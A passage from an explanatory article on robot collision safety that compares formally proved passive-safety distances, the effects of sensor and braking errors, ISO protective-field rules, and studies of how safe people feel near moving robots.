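| Passive friendly | 3.46 m |
| Passive orientation | 2.15 m from anyone in view, no minimum for anyone else |

The extra 1.31 m does not depend on the robot's speed, so slowing down can't remove it. With someone half a metre away, a passively safe robot is still allowed to move at about 0.28 m/s, but a passive friendly robot is not allowed to start moving. At 0.8 people per square metre, the density above which the cafeteria robot's planners consistently failed, each person has a square about 1.1 m wide, and a passive friendly robot would stand still. Of the four notions, passive friendly safety makes the most allowance for other people, but it is therefore also the most likely to freeze the robot.

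*Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick, 2021) proposes finding out whether a person is cooperating. The paper's self-driving car flashes its headlights when a collision becomes too likely. It then estimates from the pedestrian's next movements whether the pedestrian is trying to avoid the danger or is unaware of it. This could let a machine move more freely around attentive people, but it only keeps the probability of collision low and doesn't rule collisions out, and the paper tests it only in simulation.

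A limited field of view also restricts how sharply a robot can turn, because on a tight curve it could drive out of the area it saw when it chose the curve. Mitsch and colleagues require *γr* to be greater than the robot's own stopping distance, where *r* is the radius of the curve and *γ* is the width of the field of view in radians. For the example robot, a 180-degree view allows curves with a radius of just over 25 cm, while a 60-degree view requires at least 76 cm.

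This condition concerns only the width of the view, not its range. On a straight path the radius is infinite, so the condition holds even if the sensor has a range of only a metre. Engineers need other ways to deal with short range and with people hidden behind shelves.

### How the proof copes with curves

For a car in one lane, the prover can work with exact formulas for position. For a robot on a curve, those formulas involve sines and cosines, and no general method can automatically settle every question about them. Mitsch and colleagues avoid sines and cosines by enclosing the robot and the person in squares. However the robot turns, it can't get further from its starting point than the distance it drives, so its square extends that far in each direction. The person's square is similar. If the squares don't touch before the robot stops, the robot doesn't touch the person in that time.

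This is simple but somewhat wasteful, because the required distance must hold along one of the two map axes. Somebody standing diagonally from the example robot may therefore have to be 3.03 m away instead of 2.15 m. The proof also treats the robot as a point, so for a real robot, engineers enlarge every obstacle by the robot's shape before measuring the distance.

Another limitation of the first version of the controller is that it chooses only between full acceleration and full braking. A refined version checks the robot's planned acceleration. The example robot may then hold its speed until the walker is 1.99 m away, and brake gently at 1 m/s² until the walker is 1.84 m away. A further version measures the person's distance from the robot's curved path, which helps when the robot is turning in a small circle.

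The researchers also proved passive safety when people change direction between the robot's decisions, and when many obstacles have different top speeds. The second result is useful in a warehouse because the robot can pass a shelf at the static distance of 0.80 m and keep the longer distance only from people.

KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. The researchers supplied the invariants and simplified some of the arithmetic.

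### Inaccurate sensors and weak brakes

Separate proofs cover three imperfections. In each case the controller uses the worst value that the measurement allows:

| Imperfection | Change to the formula | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.15 m |
| Position wrong by up to 10 cm | Add the error | 2.25 m |
| Speed wrong by up to 0.1 m/s | Add the error to the measured speed | 2.31 m |
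| Brakes deliver as little as 80% of what the controller requests | Use 80% of *b* | 2.61 m |
| Brakes deliver as little as 50% | Use 50% of *b* | 3.99 m |

Weak braking is the biggest problem because it lengthens both the robot's stopping distance and the time the person has to approach. A wet floor therefore matters more for this robot than a mediocre position sensor.

Each theorem covers only one imperfection, so a robot with all three needs a further proof, though probably not a difficult one. The theorem about speed also assumes that the robot can tell exactly when it has stopped. All three theorems assume firm limits on the errors. If the position error exceeds a limit of 10 cm in one measurement out of a thousand, the guarantee becomes probabilistic too.

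As with RSS, engineers can derive a runtime monitor from these models and use it to check an unproved planner.

### Proofs that the robot arrives

Mitsch and colleagues also proved that safe robots can reach a destination, beginning with a robot that drives along an unobstructed straight line to a waypoint.

The robot must stop inside a target region, so it must approach slowly enough not to overshoot. If its approach speed is *u*, the region must be longer than *uε* + *u*²/(2*b*). At 0.5 m/s, with the example's other values, that is about 11 cm. The first theorem guarantees that the robot never overshoots the region and *can* reach it, but not that it *will*, because the controller may also brake and stay put forever.

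A stricter controller must accelerate whenever it safely can, and it provably reaches its target before a deadline. For a target 10 m away, the deadline is about 21 seconds, which is generous because the calculation assumes that the robot covers the whole distance at its slow approach speed.

Crossing someone's path is harder, because the other party could stop in the way and never leave. The model excludes this by giving the obstacle a minimum speed. Suppose a person is 5 m from the crossing point and always walks at 0.5 m/s or faster, while the robot waits 2 m before it. The person reaches the crossing within 10 seconds. The robot then notices within 0.1 seconds and needs 2 more seconds to drive across, so it can get past within about 12 seconds.

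These proofs show what other people must do for the robot to be guaranteed to arrive, but they don't solve the freezing robot problem. They cover at most one obstacle, on a fixed straight path, and even two people chatting in a doorway violate the assumption about minimum speed. The printed theorems about crossing also state only that the robot gets past. Whether it avoids a collision on the way depends on the rules built into its controller.

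### What the industrial standards require

Factories and warehouses usually make up for the lack of lanes by dividing the floor into zones. The international standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, also applies to autonomous mobile robots that carry loads. The final draft of the current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), distinguishes areas closed to everyone, areas closed to unauthorised people, and operating zones where trucks and staff mix. It excludes robots in public places, which another standard covers.

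A truck needs a way to detect people in its path. This can be a bumper that stops the truck on contact, or a "virtual bumper", usually a laser scanner that monitors an area around the truck called the protective field. According to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, the brakes must be able to stop the truck within its detection range.

On its own, this requirement resembles static safety, because it includes the truck's movement but not the person's. If the example robot had a detection range of 0.8 m, it would still be travelling at more than 1.1 m/s when it met someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s.

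The standard also sets a truck's speed limit according to the clearance around it and whether its detection is active. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) reproduced part of a table from the 2020 edition. A truck with more than 50 cm of clearance on both sides and ahead may travel at its full rated speed while its detection is active. If the detection is switched off, the limit falls to 0.3 m/s and the area needs floor markings or extra warnings.

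Robot arms that work beside people have a more explicit rule, called speed and separation monitoring. It comes from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which the 2025 revision of the main robot standard, ISO 10218, has absorbed, according to The Robot Report. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, write the smallest permissible protective field as

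*vt* + *V*(*t* + *v*/*b*) + *v*²/(2*b*) + *C*

where *t* is the reaction time of the whole safety system and *V* is a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, taken from another ISO standard. *C* allows for measurement error and for the part of a body that enters the field before the scanner detects it.

Apart from *C*, this is the passive safety distance for a robot that does not accelerate while it reacts. With the example's values, it is 2.07 m plus *C*. Factory standards and formal theorems therefore share the same idea of blame, that the machine must be at rest when anyone touches it, and neither formula leaves the person room to stop.

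The reaction time in a real installation includes the scanner, the controller and the brakes, and each extra tenth of a second adds 31 cm to the field. With a delay of half a second, it would have to extend 3.31 m plus *C*.

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) argue in *FRESHR-GSI* that the standards for robot arms do not transfer readily to mobile robots, which work in large open spaces where everyone moves about. This criticism is fair for fixed zones around a workstation but less so for the formula, since Mitsch and colleagues proved nearly the same one for a wheeled robot.

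The legal coverage has more gaps than the mathematics. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that deals with complete installations, does not cover the mobility of arms mounted on driverless trucks or mobile platforms, or robots in places open to the public. An arm that drives around a shop therefore needs other rules to govern its movement and protect customers.

### Stops and throughput

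Protective fields slow robots down even when nobody is in danger. *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance*, an article in the trade magazine Control Engineering, notes that driverless trucks commonly keep to the speed limits for areas that people use even when those areas are empty.

A larger field lets the robot move faster, but more passers-by walk into it and stop the robot. Shrinking the field reduces these stops but forces the robot to move slowly or brake harshly. Bajrami and colleagues put a camera in robot cells at two companies and recorded where people walked over several shifts. Their software then replayed these movements against each permissible field and picked the one that would lose the least time to stops and slow running.

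In one cell, the method recommended cutting the safety distance from 1.74 m to 1.44 m. With the example's delay and braking, and ignoring *C*, that would lower the top speed from about 1.3 to 1.1 m/s. Productivity nevertheless rose by 9% on average across the two cells. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because confidentiality agreements keep the full data from being published. The method doesn't weaken the guarantee, since every candidate field satisfies the formula and a safety engineer reviews the recommendation.

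The researchers could not recruit a third company. Firms worried about data protection and did not want to repeat the risk assessment for a cell that had already passed. In a survey of German robot installers that the researchers cite, 75% said safety standards limited the performance of collaborative robots, but only 32% thought reassessing a working cell with such data was worthwhile.

Recalculating the field continuously can save more time. One such method, cited by Bajrami and colleagues, cut task times by up to 61% compared with a fixed field, though only under idealised conditions.

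A robot can also slow down before it stops. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a factory workstation slowed to 70% of normal speed if anything entered a band 30 to 60 cm wide around the table, and stopped if anything entered its working area. Workers triggered the system repeatedly as they loaded and unloaded materials. At 1.6 m/s a person crosses the band in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, so it gives little warning of someone walking straight in. The paper describes the system as a prototype without safety certification.

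Amazon is considering speed limits for its warehouse robots that depend on their distance from people. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents a proposal that limits a robot to 1 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m. The robot must also always stay further from people than its braking distance. Under the proposal, an unnecessary stop counts as a fault because it can make the robot fail its task.

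The bands are easy to check against passive safety. The last column uses the example's braking, acceleration and delay, with a walker at 1.5 m/s:

| Robot's speed | Closest distance at which the proposal allows it | Passive safety distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 3.03 m |
| 1 m/s | 1 m | 1.38 m |
| 0.5 m/s | Braking distance, about 6 cm | 0.75 m |

Stronger brakes, at about 3 m/s², would make the bands in the first two rows wide enough if the robot did not accelerate while reacting. The last row has a different problem. Staying further away than the braking distance at all times would ensure passive safety, because the gap could reach zero only if the robot had stopped. But a robot that starts braking only when the gap has shrunk to the braking distance will violate this condition, because the person is still walking. The condition is the right goal but not an invariant, so the controller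 needs the longer distance to achieve it.

In crowded public places, designers may have to accept some contact and make it harmless. At 0.3 m/s the example robot needs only 53 cm for passive safety, and a bump at that speed is fairly gentle. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), testers drove Pepper, a humanoid robot intended for a public library, at a target speed of 0.3 m/s into devices that imitate the human body. They noted that the robot went faster under remote control and then exceeded the acceptable force. In another test, a park-cleaning robot detected a standing child but missed the leg of a charcoal grill.

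### Do people feel safe at these distances?

A robot that stops a hand's width from someone's face satisfies passive safety but may still frighten them. *FRESHR-GSI* builds on research into interpersonal distance, which puts intimate space within 46 cm of a person, personal space within 1.2 m and social space within 3.7 m. The paper cites earlier studies in which people considered an approaching robot safe if it could stop in their personal space, and unsafe if it entered their intimate space.

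By this standard, the ISO formula is adequate for people who stand still. Suppose a robot moving at 0.75 m/s responds at the distance the formula requires, which is 98 cm without the margin *C*. It stops 76 cm from the person, inside personal space but outside intimate space. But if the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the two may be touching by the time it stops. The robot would need another 46 cm to stay out of intimate space in that case.

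Pandey and colleagues turn these zones into a score between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). For a robot and a person who are approaching each other, the score is

((*d* − *w*²/(2*b*) − 0.46)/3.24)^*ρ*

where *d* is their distance in metres, *w* is the speed at which they are closing and *ρ* adjusts the score to a person's feelings. A lower *ρ* means that the person tolerates a closer robot. The software treats results below 0 as 0 and results above 1 as 1.

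For a robot and a walker both moving at 1.5 m/s, the braking term is 2.25 m. This equals the passive friendly distance if both react instantly and slow down at the same rate. The score is 0 at any distance below 2.71 m and reaches 1 only at 5.95 m. A robot that kept exactly to the passive safety distance of 2.15 m would therefore score 0, the worst possible result.

In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), the same researchers compared the score with the feelings of 61 people, average age 20, at the University of Georgia. The robot acted as a medical evacuation vehicle on an 11 m route. Thirty participants stood by as it passed, and 31 played casualties whom it collected and carried. Each participant experienced two runs at 0.3 m/s, two at 0.75 m/s and two at 0.5 m/s under hidden remote control.

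| Measure | Bystanders | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Overall safety, out of 7 | 5.46 | 4.23 |
| Safety at particular moments, out of 5 | 4.29 | 3.85 |
| Trust in the robot, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.20 |
| Average fitted *ρ* | 0.97 | 0.29 |

Both groups felt fairly safe, and bystanders felt safer than casualties. Judging by the fitted values of *ρ*, however, casualties seem to have been the more tolerant group, and the paper at one point says that they felt safer. A likely explanation is that the robot came much closer to the casualties, who felt less safe than the bystanders but safer than the distance alone would predict.

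Distance and speed explain only part of how safe people felt. The correlation between the fitted score and the overall safety rating was 0.45 for bystanders and 0.51 for casualties, so the score accounts for about a fifth to a quarter of the variation. These figures overstate how well the score predicts the ratings, because the researchers had fitted *ρ* to other safety ratings from the same people. Participants who found the robot predictable or felt relaxed also tended to have higher scores. A robot that stops abruptly at a safe distance might therefore worry people more than one that slows down early.

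The study varied the robot's speed and the participant's role but did not compare stopping distances, so it did not test the ISO distances or show directly whether a protective field is large enough for comfort. Its participants were young students in a staged exercise, who may react differently from warehouse staff or elderly patients.

Casualties' own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5 the second time, which suggests that they were getting used to the robot. The paper concludes instead that they felt less safe, because their average score fell from 0.88 to 0.83. That score also depends on the recorded distances and speeds, so the ratings are better evidence of how safe people felt.
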